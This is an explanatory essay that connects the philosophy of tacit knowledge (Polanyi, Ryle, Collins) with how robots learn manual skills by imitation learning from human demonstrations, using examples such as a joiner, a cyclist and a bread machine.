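# Imitation learning and the tacit knowledge of skilled manual workers

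## What tacit knowledge is and how robots learn from demonstrations

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but do not, or cannot, put into words. It makes up a large part of skilled manual work, which people learn mostly by watching others and practising. In imitation learning, a robot learns to do a task from examples of someone doing it. Engineers now use it for jobs such as folding laundry and fitting valves together. Because the method needs recordings of people at work but no written account of how they do it, it bears on an old argument about whether machines can take over skills that people have but cannot explain.

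### Skill without words

In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*, the labour economist Piore recalls that as a doctoral student he expected new production equipment to arrive with a blueprint for installing and running it, and he planned to collect these blueprints and compare them across plants. He found that installation was far more improvised. The engineers who designed a machine, or the vendor who sold it, worked with the plant's maintenance craftspeople to get it running, then gradually handed it over to operators with less schooling. The operators ran the machine, and often altered it to make it easier to run, but had great trouble saying what they were doing. Piore thinks they understood the work differently from the engineers, in which case the handover created new knowledge.

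The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and his standard example was the cyclist. Someone can ride a bicycle well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. They must know how to make the many small muscular movements involved, since they make them, but they cannot say what those movements are.

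Even if skilled workers could state the rules they follow, this would not help learners much. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride by studying it. When the bicycle tips, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt.

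Polanyi's explanation relies on a distinction between two kinds of awareness. Someone learning to feel their way in the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, the jerks fade and they feel the tip touching things. They now attend *from* the pressure in the hand *to* the object at the far end. Polanyi calls the awareness of the object focal and the awareness of the pressure subsidiary. He finds the same structure in recognising a face, where we see the person but cannot list the features that told us who it was. Such clues are hard to put into words because they work only while our attention is on something else, and a pianist who concentrates on their fingers can be forced to stop playing.

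Polanyi argues that neither motion studies nor teaching can fully convey a skill. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, which may help in training, but a learner who has mastered each movement still has to find the knack of coordinating them. People do teach skills, but a teacher's instructions and examples always leave a gap. Pupils close it by their own effort, and in doing so discover something the teacher could not say.

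In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacked the doctrine that to act intelligently is to consider a rule first and then act on it. Imagine a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim they can think of. The poor player memorises them all but still plays badly, because they do not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Adding a maxim about when to apply the others does not solve the problem, since that one needs applying too. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, none could begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a stock of facts, and that people show it by doing the thing, as a cook does by cooking.

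Ryle and Polanyi disagree about how fully a skill can be put into words. Ryle thought it possible in principle to state why a competent person succeeds, and he regarded recipes and manuals as principles that people had extracted from good practice for novices. But he argued that someone could have the complete statement and still lack the skill. Polanyi thought any such statement would always be incomplete.

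### Polanyi's paradox

Both arguments seemed to pose a problem for automation, though neither was about computers. To program a machine to do a task, a programmer has to know the steps. The economist Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, observed that nobody knows the steps of a great many tasks. People break an egg over the edge of a bowl, or tidy a cupboard, without knowing the rules they follow. He named this constraint Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had displaced bookkeepers and clerks, whose procedures were explicit, but few cleaners or cooks. His argument assumes less than the philosophers' did, because the programmer is stuck whether the rules are impossible to state or people have just never worked them out.

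One way to work around this constraint is to simplify the environment until explicit rules are enough. In Autor's example, robots fit windscreens on assembly lines, where every car arrives in the same position. But in 2014 the firms that replaced broken windscreens still sent technicians, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame required constant adjustment.

Machine learning offered a way around this problem. Autor gives the example of recognising a chair. A programmer who lists legs, a seat and a back will exclude some chairs, and a programmer who loosens the list will let in tables. A learning algorithm instead uses a large set of labelled pictures to infer statistically which features go with the label. Autor suggested that a machine might master a task in the same way, by studying successful examples of people doing it, without being told the rules.

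This has worked better than many expected. Cars now drive themselves through traffic, as Lowney (2026) notes in *The Rise of the Machine*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had held that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. Lowney thinks Polanyi's own account helps to explain why they can. In a neural network, many inputs that mean little separately combine into a meaningful output, much as clues combine when we recognise a face. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the output is right, without anyone writing down a rule. The resulting skill is about as hard to put into words as the cyclist's. As Autor remarked, programmers cannot get such a program to explain why it does what it does.

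Autor also reported doubts about learning from examples. An object is a chair because someone built it for sitting on, and that purpose may be hard to infer from any number of pictures. Some researchers suspected that learning from examples would get things right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Piore calls Autor's conclusions premature because economists who analyse work this way divide jobs into separate tasks, whereas the knowledge he saw on the factory floor was closely connected to the operators' surroundings and their dealings with colleagues. His criticism applies fairly strongly to robot learning, where a typical dataset consists of short recordings of one task at a time.

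### Training a policy on demonstrations

Imitation learning starts with a record of someone doing the task. *π0.7*, a report by Ai, Amin and colleagues from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a typical format. At each time step, the system stores an observation and an action. The observation consists of images from several cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. The action is the command that moved the joints or the gripper. A person usually adds a short instruction such as "clean up the kitchen".

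From these records engineers train a policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to predict what the demonstrator did. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

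Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs, $o_t$ is the observation at time step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took at that step. A candidate policy $\pi$ assigns probability $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ to that action given that observation. The sum adds the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole dataset, and $\arg\max$ selects the policy with the largest total, $\hat{\pi}$, which the robot will use.

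The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded or what the demonstrator was trying to do. A policy scores well by giving high probability to what the person did, whereas reinforcement learning rewards good outcomes. Engineers using imitation learning therefore rely on good demonstrations. They also have to deal with compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where it makes further mistakes.

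Nearly all large robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, an "action chunk", and carry out some or all of it before looking again, even though looking at every step would give the robot fresher information. Lazzati and colleagues tested the three usual explanations for why chunking helps, which are that it reproduces the smoothness of human movement, that it leaves fewer decision points at which errors can build up, and that predicting further ahead helps the network learn better internal features. None held up on a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunking or better, and the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from what the cameras had shown ten steps earlier. In some other settings, the delay explained only part of the benefit. Chunking also helped there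 because a policy that has learned to predict actions from observations of many different ages works like several policies combined, which is more robust than any one of them.

Chunking also has a theoretical justification in some cases. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks keep a cloned policy stable if the system being controlled is itself stable without correction.

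A recording pairs each movement with the image from the same instant, but people take time to respond, so a movement is often a response to something the person saw a moment earlier. The robot must therefore also learn how long before the movement the clue appeared.

A second complication arises when there are several good ways to act. If half the demonstrators reach round an obstacle from the left and half from the right, a policy that outputs the average will drive the arm into it. Flow matching is one remedy, and *ACG* (2025) describes the procedure. During training, the system mixes a real action chunk with random noise and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise towards the real actions. To act, the robot starts with pure noise and adjusts it in small steps along the predicted directions until it becomes a usable chunk. Different starting noise can produce different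 actions, so the policy can go left on one attempt and right on the next. Diffusion policies work similarly, learning to remove noise bit by bit.

It is unclear how much of this variety survives training. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues show in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot give much probability to many widely separated options. To cover them all, the map has to change abruptly or pass through in-between actions that no demonstrator took. They also find that standard simulation benchmarks contain few situations with several valid actions, and that plain regression, which predicts a single answer, remains competitive there. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) likewise reports an absence of such variety. Even when a demonstrator does vary, the policy often learns only one way of acting for each observation.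 *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) traces this to the data, in which camera images never repeat exactly. Each observation therefore comes with only one recorded action, and nothing in the dataset explicitly shows that the person might have acted differently. A joiner who knows three ways to free a stuck drawer may thus pass on only one of them for any given drawer.

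### Three ways to record a worker

The oldest method is to guide the robot's arm through the task by hand while its motors cancel out its weight. *ATG-MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this accounts for 41 per cent of the demonstration methods in the literature on robotic assembly, where accurate reproduction matters most. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm that the robot copies. In wearable recording, the worker does the job with their own hands, without a robot, while cameras, gloves or hand-held grippers record what happens.

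*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-guiding with two kinds of teleoperation, by joystick and by hand gesture. Eight people recorded 168 demonstrations of three tasks, and the robot replayed each demonstration, usually at least three times. On the easiest task, moving a peg to a bowl, replays succeeded most often after joystick control, at 99 per cent, compared with 88 per cent after hand-guiding. Hand-guiding did better than the joystick on tasks that needed careful orientation or continuous contact. When the task was wrapping a cable round a fixture, 58 per cent of replays succeeded after hand-guiding, 53 per cent after joystick control and 49 per cent after gestures. Hand-guided demonstrations of that task took about 24 seconds, while the other two methods took more than a minute. The study is small, and most participants were new to at least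 one of the methods. It also measured how well the robot repeated a recording, which is easier than learning a policy from it.

Its description of the errors is more informative than the percentages. Joystick users had to split each motion into separate shifts and rotations and think about which button to press. Like Polanyi's pianist, they attended to the means of doing the work instead of the work itself, so the system recorded partly their skill and partly their struggle with the controls. Practice should reduce this problem, as it does with the stick, and better interfaces also help. Huang and colleagues cite a virtual-reality system that sped up novices' cup-stacking demonstrations by 66 per cent. But teleoperation still needs extra hardware and can suffer from lag, and unless the controls feed forces back, the operator cannot feel what the gripper is touching.

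Hand-guiding keeps the person close to the work, but it requires safe physical access to the robot and some strength. The guide also has to watch the position of the whole arm, not just the tool as a worker normally would. Both methods record a person operating a robot rather than using the tool directly, as a plasterer does when holding a trowel.

Wearable recording leaves the worker's ordinary way of working more or less intact, but it captures a human hand and contains no commands that a robot could execute. According to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of first-person video, human video usually supplies visual examples and robot data supplies executable actions. Somebody has to translate between the two embodiments, for example from a hand with five fingers and skin to a two-jawed gripper. This can be done for simple jobs. Huang and colleagues describe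 a system that tracked hands in footage from a single ordinary camera and got a robot arm to reproduce 15 assembly tasks. However, video alone does not measure how hard the hand was pressing.

### Models that add language and prediction

Few groups now train a general-purpose policy on demonstrations alone. A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on large quantities of images and text, which engineers adapt to output robot movements. The earlier training provides some information about what a fridge looks like and what "open" means, and the demonstrations have to supply the movement. In Ai and colleagues' model, a network of about four billion parameters handles images and language, and a smaller one of 860 million generates action chunks by flow matching. They found that if a large, mixed collection of recordings is labelled only with instructions, the model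 averages different strategies together. So they added to each recording a description of the current step, a score from one to five for how well the job went, a note of any mistakes, and sometimes a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. They used pictures partly because some details, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, are hard to put into words.

A world action model, as *EVO-WAM* (2026) defines it, takes the current images, the state of the robot and an instruction, and generates both a short video of the expected future and the movements meant to bring it about. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes designs that do this in two stages, with one model generating the future and a second working out the actions that would produce it, as well as several designs that combine the stages. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports a shift towards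 single networks that learn both tasks together, so that errors in predicting the scene also correct the part that chooses movements. Some of these models predict the scene only during training, not when the robot acts. A network of this kind can learn from video with no recorded actions, including video of human hands, which is far more plentiful than robot data. But *Physical AI* (2026) points out that systems which infer actions from such video still need to map them to the body of the particular robot.

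With all of these methods, programmers don't have to state the rules. The learner still has to work out from examples what the teacher could not say, which is the difficulty Polanyi identified. A robot has only what the recording contains, usually images, positions and commands, perhaps with a sentence of instruction and a score. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge goes unsaid because of circumstance, somatic knowledge because of the nature of the body, and collective knowledge because it belongs to a social group. There is no reason to expect recordings to capture all three equally well.

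## Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into kinds partly to sort out his own earlier work. In the early 1970s he studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and a referee told him that his subject was tacit knowledge, a term he had never heard. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a 2011 reply to two reviewers, he admits that everything he had written on it since then failed to distinguish three different things. They are easy to confuse because they usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) separates them by the reason the knowledge goes unsaid.

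### Why the knowledge goes unsaid

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but does not. They may be keeping it secret, or it may not occur to them that anyone needs to hear it. Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". Asking the right question is often enough to draw some of it out, but only a bit at a time, because there will always be details that nobody has noticed yet.

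Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, argues that relational tacit knowledge does not belong in the scheme. If an expert knows something and fails to mention it, the expert has explicit knowledge and the learner is ignorant, so neither has tacit knowledge. Collins's 2011 reply partly answers this objection. He is interested in how knowledge passes between people, and until somebody mentions the missing item, the learner can get it only by spending time with the expert, as with any other tacit skill. That seems a good enough reason to keep the category when thinking about robots, because a fact that a demonstrator never mentions is as absent from the robot's instructions as one that the demonstrator could not express.

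Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. Taber compares a walker to an executive who decides to go to the library and leaves the details to a technical department. Collins believes that science can in principle describe how the body and brain handle those details, so he counts somatic tacit knowledge as explicable too.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group. Knowing how to use a language is a standard example. Collins thinks this knowledge resists being put into words because no set of rules can contain all the rules for applying it. He takes this argument from Wittgenstein, and it is close to Ryle's argument about the chess player. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) recounts an illustration from Collins's earlier work. Most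 people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, 12, 14, 16. The instruction to go on in the same way does not determine that answer, and neither does the instruction to keep adding a 2, since someone might write 82, 822, 8222. In some settings the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" People know which answer fits the setting because they share a way of life with the person asking.

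Collins leaves open whether collective knowledge will always stay tacit, but he says that nobody can foresee how to make it explicit by building step by step on what we know now. He compares the social to gravity as Newton understood it, a mysterious action at a distance with obvious effects, and allows that some genius might explain the social tomorrow.

Individual judgements that draw on collective knowledge can be easy to state. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), had run a video study of medical consultations in which participants seemed able to put some of these judgements into words. He thinks nobody could derive a universal rule, such as a formula that predicts how satisfied patients will be with their doctors. Similarly, a foreman may be able to explain why a particular joint is unacceptable without being able to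 say in advance what would make one acceptable.

### The bicycle, on Earth and on the Moon

Collins splits Polanyi's favourite example in two. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, and riding it through traffic is partly collective.

Polanyi's rule for balancing, with the strength of gravity written in, is

$$r \approx \frac{v^2}{g\,\alpha}$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the curve the rider must steer, $v$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\alpha$ is the angle of tilt in radians, which must be small. At five metres per second, with a tilt of about six degrees, the rider needs a curve with a radius of roughly 25 metres, but no one could calculate this quickly enough to keep the bicycle upright.

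Collins imagines cycling on the Moon, where things fall more slowly. A rider there might have time to notice the tilt, consult the rule for balancing and steer accordingly, much as people follow the instructions for assembling a bookcase. Balancing would then no longer depend on tacit knowledge. Collins uses the example to argue that how to balance can be put into words, and that it is tacit for us because our bodies limit us to thinking slowly compared with how fast we fall.

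Taken literally, the example needs weaker gravity than the Moon's. The tilt of a toppling object nearly triples in about $\sqrt{h/g}$, where $h$ is the height of its centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of one metre, that is 0.3 seconds on Earth and 0.8 seconds on the Moon, and the extra half second gives a rider little time for arithmetic. But the argument requires only that a rider could use the rule if gravity were weak enough or the rider's brain quick enough. A robot might be quick enough on Earth. In a magazine article that Thornton quotes, Collins says this possibility makes balancing "not quite so tacit after all".

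ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes a video in which Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist, tries a bicycle that his welder friends have altered so that the wheel turns the opposite way to the handlebars. To his surprise, he cannot ride it, although anyone can state the change in a sentence. An engineer could adapt a bicycle-riding robot by reversing the sign of its steering command. The difficulty lies in how people store the skill, as Collins would expect.

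In traffic, a cyclist also has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way, and how small a gap other road users will tolerate. The answers vary from one country to another, and falling more slowly would not help with either judgment. Collins took the same view of driving a car through traffic, but machines now do this.

### One job, all three kinds

Collins holds that nearly every activity contains all three kinds of tacit knowledge. He never meant that a trade or a person exemplifies one kind, with bodily skill for the labourer and social judgement for the manager. He was "taken aback" when Lowney, in a review for the Polanyi Society, gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, Collins says, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. A martial artist could win by hitting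 the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move by the group's standard.

A joiner is hanging a new door in an old house. She cuts it a centimetre short because the owner has told her that a thick carpet is coming next week. She would explain this to her apprentice, but she assumes he has heard, so for him the reason is relational tacit knowledge. She uses somatic tacit knowledge to plane the edge, easing off when she feels the blade begin to tear the grain, though she could not describe what her wrists do. Then she finds that the frame is crooked. She can keep the door square and accept an uneven gap, or cut it to follow the frame. She relies on collective tacit knowledge to judge which the customer and the trade will accept, since a crooked door may suit a cottage where nothing is straight but look wrong in a new office.

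A video of the job would show the worker cutting the door crooked and a centimetre short, but not why either was right. She would not notice herself moving from one kind of knowledge to another. Henry observes that the boundaries between these kinds are not always clear or fixed, and that a doctor looking at a rash experiences all three in the same way.

Collins thinks people can acquire the collective knowledge of a job without doing it. According to Lowney's review, he places most of this knowledge in a group's language, and points out that blind people can talk competently about colour. On that view, someone who spent years in conversation with joiners could learn a good deal about what they accept without ever cutting a door. Recordings of hands and tools would then be a poor source of this knowledge. Text would be a more promising one for a policy built on a model trained on text, if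 machines can acquire such knowledge from text at all.

### Four senses of "explicable"

Collins calls bodily skill explicable without meaning that the worker could explain it. He starts from strings, which are physical things with a pattern, such as ink on a page or sound waves in the air. A string means nothing until someone interprets it. He counts knowledge as explicit if people can, to some extent and in the right circumstances, pass it on through strings.

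Collins distinguishes four ways of making knowledge explicit. Elaboration means supplying a longer string, as when the joiner adds a remark about the carpet. Transformation means turning one string into another that the learner can use, for example by deciphering a coded message. Mechanisation means building a machine that does what the person does. Explanation means giving a scientific account of the causes, as Polanyi's formula does for balance. Collins concedes that he put this list together by hard labour, and would be happier with a theory that showed why it has exactly four entries. According to Lowney's review, he also distinguishes eight degrees of "cannot", from inconvenient to impossible.

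Collins's inclusion of mechanisation is surprising, since building a machine that rides a bicycle is not the same as telling someone how to ride. He includes it because he sees no fundamental difference between how a machine works and how one string is converted into another. Both are chains of cause and effect, and someone who has built the machine can state how its parts combine to produce the result. Lowney compares this to a logical proof, which proceeds by mechanical steps from premises to a conclusion, so that a working machine is like a proof that the steps built into it are enough to do the job.

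But Lowney also objected that strings alone are not knowledge, no matter how a machine transforms them, because somebody has to interpret them. Collins replied that he had neglected to say that nobody would build a machine unless they could "use/interpret it", and that this is why building one makes knowledge explicit.

Collins joined use and interpretation with a slash, but imitation learning separates them. An engineer who programs a robot with Polanyi's formula can point to the line of code that converts tilt into steering. If she trains a policy on demonstrations instead, she can use the result but can hardly interpret it. If use is enough to make a skill explicit, every successful robot does so, even when nobody has learned anything they could pass on to an apprentice. But if interpretation is also required, most robots trained this way make nothing explicit, and their successes do not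 support Collins's claim about bodily knowledge. He probably means that use is enough, since he lists neural networks alongside cats, dogs and paint sprayers as examples of mechanism in a passage that Thornton quotes.

### Is bodily skill irreducible too?

Lowney, following Polanyi, thinks the line between bodily and collective knowledge is much less sharp than Collins makes it. In his 2011 review, he points out that a fighter's body may respond to an unfamiliar strike in a new and fitting way. He also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the roles of body and culture in an improvising jazz musician's choice of the next chord.

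More recently, Lowney has argued that neural networks are irreducible in the same way. Programmers can describe a network's behaviour with rules, but exceptions keep turning up, so the rules need further refining. He finds the same mismatch in people, whose skilled movements never quite fit the rules that helped them learn.

According to Lowney, Collins treats such networks as plain mechanisms because training them resembles conditioning an animal with rewards, and because they can run on an ordinary digital computer. Lowney rejects both reasons. He argues that conditioning makes a response more likely but doesn't fix it. A dog that has learned to sit must still make a difficult decision when a rabbit runs by. As for the computer, he argues that a complete low-level description can leave out what matters. A full physical description of a steam engine, for example, would not reveal whether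 the engine was working or broken, because "working" and "broken" are engineering terms.

Collins had already replied to the examples from 2011. He agreed that the fighter and the craftsman draw on something irreducible, but said it is the collective knowledge that their activities contain along with relational and somatic knowledge. This reply works fairly well for the jazz musician, since listeners and other players decide what counts as a good chord. It is less convincing for the unfamiliar strike, because a fighter who ducks in time has succeeded whatever the community thinks. If the movement was new, it is hard to see what the group contributed to it.

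Robots are unlikely to settle this dispute, because both accounts allow for a robot that succeeds. If one learned to duck, Collins would conclude that ducking had been explicable all along, while Lowney says that for Polanyi it could mean the machine had risen to a higher level of organisation. Their disagreement about collective knowledge is more useful. Lowney agrees that computers cannot yet use it as people do, but he sees it as one of a series of levels with a similar structure, so he has less reason than Collins to expect machines to stop at that level.

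### Knowledge, or the task?

Thornton accuses Collins of changing the subject. In typing, one of Collins's own examples, a skilled typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, a beginner who hunts for each letter has explicit knowledge, and a typing machine has no knowledge. An account of tacit knowledge should distinguish these cases, whereas Collins focuses on the process of typing, which they share. He grants that people slow down when they think about the keys, but says this has "nothing to do with knowledge as knowledge".

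Oddly, this means that if an engineer in another country builds a robot that rides by Polanyi's formula, every cyclist's knowledge of balancing becomes less tacit, even though the cyclists haven't changed. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and attributes it to the broad definition of strings. Almost any physical object counts as a string, so almost any process that someone can mechanise or explain counts as explicit, and little is left to count as tacit.

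Two years earlier, Collins had defended studying knowledge as a kind of stuff that passes between people. He thought it a mistake to start from human experience, which depends on the bodies we happen to have. He wrote that anyone who can ride a bicycle knows how to, whether or not they know how they do it. In his view, machines can also do things, but we should not credit them with knowledge because they do not share our social life. He admitted that it was "not quite squared-away" to treat knowledge as stuff while insisting that only humans are knowers.

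Thornton seems to be right about people. But Collins's attention to the task is an advantage for an engineer, who wants to know whether a machine can do the job rather than what the job is like for the person doing it. Still, "explicable" is a weak claim. A robot that can plane a door is evidence that the task can be mechanised, but not that the joiner could have described it or that she does it the same way.

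### Too many rules, or the wrong form of rule?

Collins argues that rules for cycling exist, but the skill remains tacit because people cannot apply them in time. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks the real obstacle is not speed. His example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox effortlessly in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone. That depends on how hard he pushed, which depended on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that because each quantity continuously affects the others, no list of if-then rules can capture the skill, however long the list or fast the reader. He concludes that bodily skill cannot be written down, even in principle.

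The Cook Ding example counts against Collins more strongly than Cheng makes explicit. A cyclist who stops to think falls over, but Cook Ding can carve a dead ox as slowly as he likes. The Moon's weaker gravity would give the cyclist more time to think, but Cook Ding already has that time and still could not hand over his skill as a set of instructions. Something other than lack of time must be keeping it tacit.

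His conclusion goes too far. Polanyi's formula relates speed, tilt and radius in one short line, although all three vary continuously and affect one another. Control engineers routinely write equations for systems of this kind. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that inevitably lose information, but a formula may still be accurate enough to keep a bicycle upright. A trained policy is also a finite set of numbers in a digital computer. If one ever carved an ox as well as Cook Ding, those numbers would amount to a written description of how to do it. Collins would count that as mechanisation, even though no apprentice could learn from the numbers.

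Cheng gives a good reason why manuals fail and apprentices have to practise, but he gives no reason to think machines will fail, and does not claim to. He says that robotics made its real breakthroughs once engineers turned from rules to reinforcement learning and imitation learning.

### What the scheme predicts for robots

According to Lowney's review for the Polanyi Society, Collins offered his division as a "hostage to fortune", meaning a claim that evidence could show to be false. The division has fairly definite consequences for learning from demonstrations, though Collins did not frame it in those terms.

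If a robot fails because it lacks relational knowledge, telling it the missing fact should fix the failure. One note about the carpet should help more than a thousand additional recordings of doors without it. If robots kept making the same mistakes after engineers supplied the fact in a form the policy could use, either the knowledge was not relational or the category is not very useful.

When a skill relies on somatic knowledge, a robot with suitable hardware should be able to match skilled people at tasks where a physical measurement determines success, such as balancing a load or planing an edge flat, without any experience of social life. This prediction would be wrong if robots with senses and reactions at least as good as a person's remained far below human skill, however much data and practice they had.

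The prediction about collective knowledge is the riskiest. A robot may reproduce a trade's standards in the situations its recordings cover, but it should go wrong when the right standard depends on social circumstances the recordings don't settle, such as when it finds a crooked frame in a type of building it has never worked in. More recordings of movement should not help much, and a person would have to keep telling it what is acceptable. To refute this prediction, a robot would have to take on unfamiliar jobs of this kind, without anyone setting the standard for each one, and make decisions that experienced joiners could not tell from a colleague's.

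Some of Collins's critics give reasons to expect this. Taber argues that people must be picking up cues when they judge what a situation calls for, and that someone could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, says Collins's evidence shows only that people interact socially, not that there are facts about the collective as such. If that is right, each joiner built up her sense of acceptable work from a limited number of encounters with customers and colleagues, and a machine with a good enough record of similar encounters might do the same.

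Whoever runs such a test has to sort the skills before seeing the results. Otherwise, each time a machine succeeds at something supposedly collective, a defender of the scheme can say that the skill must have been somatic. Lowney complains that people who draw lines between humans and machines keep retreating in this way. In the joiner's case, the experimenters would have to write down in advance that the decision about the crooked frame is collective, and keep that classification if the robot gets it right.

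## What it means to capture a skill

Testing whether a robot has captured a joiner's skill requires first deciding what counts as capturing it. In one sense, the robot must now contain whatever the joiner knew. This is hard to check, because nobody can locate the skill by inspecting a joiner or a trained network. A much weaker sense requires only that the robot make the same product, but a factory that makes identical doors would also qualify, even if its methods owe nothing to any joiner.

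A definition between these two is more useful. A machine captures a skill to the extent that it can do what the skilled worker does, across the conditions she normally works in, without other people compensating for what it can't do. To measure this, we need to know how widely the conditions varied and what the people around the machine were doing.

### Which actions can be copied

Some actions are much easier to capture than others. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch tried to explain why in their 1998 book *The Shape of Actions*. They call an action mimeomorphic if people aim, or are content, to do it the same way in similar situations, so anyone who reproduces the behaviour has done the action properly. In a polimorphic action, the right behaviour changes with the social situation, so copying what someone did last time may be a mistake. According to an article on the software-testing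 site DevelopSense, "mimeo" refers to copying, as in "mimeograph", and "poli" is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city". A golf swing is mimeomorphic, because the golfer wants to avoid variation, while conversation is polimorphic.

Spraying a batch of identical chairs is a clear manual example of a mimeomorphic action. Collins describes an early robot that recorded a skilled painter's movements on magnetic tape as the painter guided its spray head round an intricate metal chair. Playing the tape made the arm repeat the movements, which was enough because the painter would have sprayed the next chair with the same ones. Collins also classes kneading dough as mimeomorphic, but this is more doubtful because a baker works a stiff dough differently from a wet one. Collins can keep the classification if the two doughs count as different situations, each with its own correct movement, but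 then "the same behaviour" has to include adjustments that a tape could not make.

Deciding how to finish a loaf is clearly polimorphic, because bakers vary the size, shape and crust, and how much trouble they take, according to who will eat the bread and when. Measuring out the salt is harder to classify. Collins calls it polimorphic when a master baker does it by eye, adding a pinch more or less to get the exact taste required. But choosing the taste seems to be the social part, and once the baker has done that, good scales are enough to measure out the salt.

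A recording may not show which kind of action it contains, just as a video of the joiner would not show why she cut the door crooked. A robot can safely copy a painter's movements for the next chair in a batch. But if the painter sprayed a single chair to suit a customer who planned to stand it against a wall, the robot would need to know where the next customer's chair was going.

### The baker and the bread machine

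The best-known dispute about capturing a manual skill concerns the first home bread-making machine, which the Japanese company Matsushita Electric Industrial brought out in the late 1980s. *La máquina de hacer pan* (Mondaca, 2023) reports that the early versions made poor bread and the developers could not work out why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, suggested learning from the expert baker at the Osaka International Hotel. He could not tell the team what they needed to know, so Tanaka became his apprentice. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and described this to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". After a year of trial and error, they had a machine that reproduced the movement and sold extremely well.

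The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous in their 1995 book *The Knowledge-Creating Company*. In their account, Tanaka first acquired the baker's tacit knowledge by working alongside him, which they call socialisation. She then made it explicit using a figure of speech, which they call externalisation, and the team built the result into the machine and its manual. On this view, tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has yet put into words, and a company that puts it into words can build it into a product.

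Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. Collins later published an adapted version of their analysis, which covers part of the work of making a loaf.

| Part of the job | Master baker | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the work | Polimorphic | People do it; polimorphic |
| Choosing recipe, size and crust | Polimorphic | People do it, from a short list; polimorphic |
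| Coping with different ingredients and brands | Polimorphic | People do it; polimorphic |
| Deciding how far the loaf may vary | Polimorphic | The machine's designers do it; polimorphic |
| Picking up the ingredients | Mimeomorphic | People do it; mimeomorphic |
| Measuring | Polimorphic | People do it; now mimeomorphic |
| Setting the program and dough size | Not needed | People do it; mimeomorphic |
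| Mixing and kneading | Mimeomorphic | The machine does it |
| Shaping | Mimeomorphic | The machine does it |
| Baking | Mimeomorphic | The machine does it |

The machine took over only actions that Collins classes as mimeomorphic. Its users still had to buy the ingredients, cope with different brands, choose a recipe, clean the machine and get it repaired. They also did the measuring, but the manufacturer supplied cups and instructions for levelling them off, so that users could repeat an exact quantity without the baker's eye. Most of the variety disappeared, because the machine offers a few programs and packs of ready-prepared ingredients, whereas a master baker can adjust almost anything about a loaf to suit the people who will eat it.

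Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the machine had not incorporated the baker's tacit knowledge. They called it a "social prosthesis", a device that works because the people around it make up for what it lacks. Collins's other example is the pocket calculator. If he uses one to convert his height of 69 inches, it displays 175.26 centimetres, which is too precise because his height changes by more than a hundredth of a centimetre with every breath. People round the answer without noticing that they have corrected it. In 2010 Collins thought computers could not choose the right precision, but language models can now do this.

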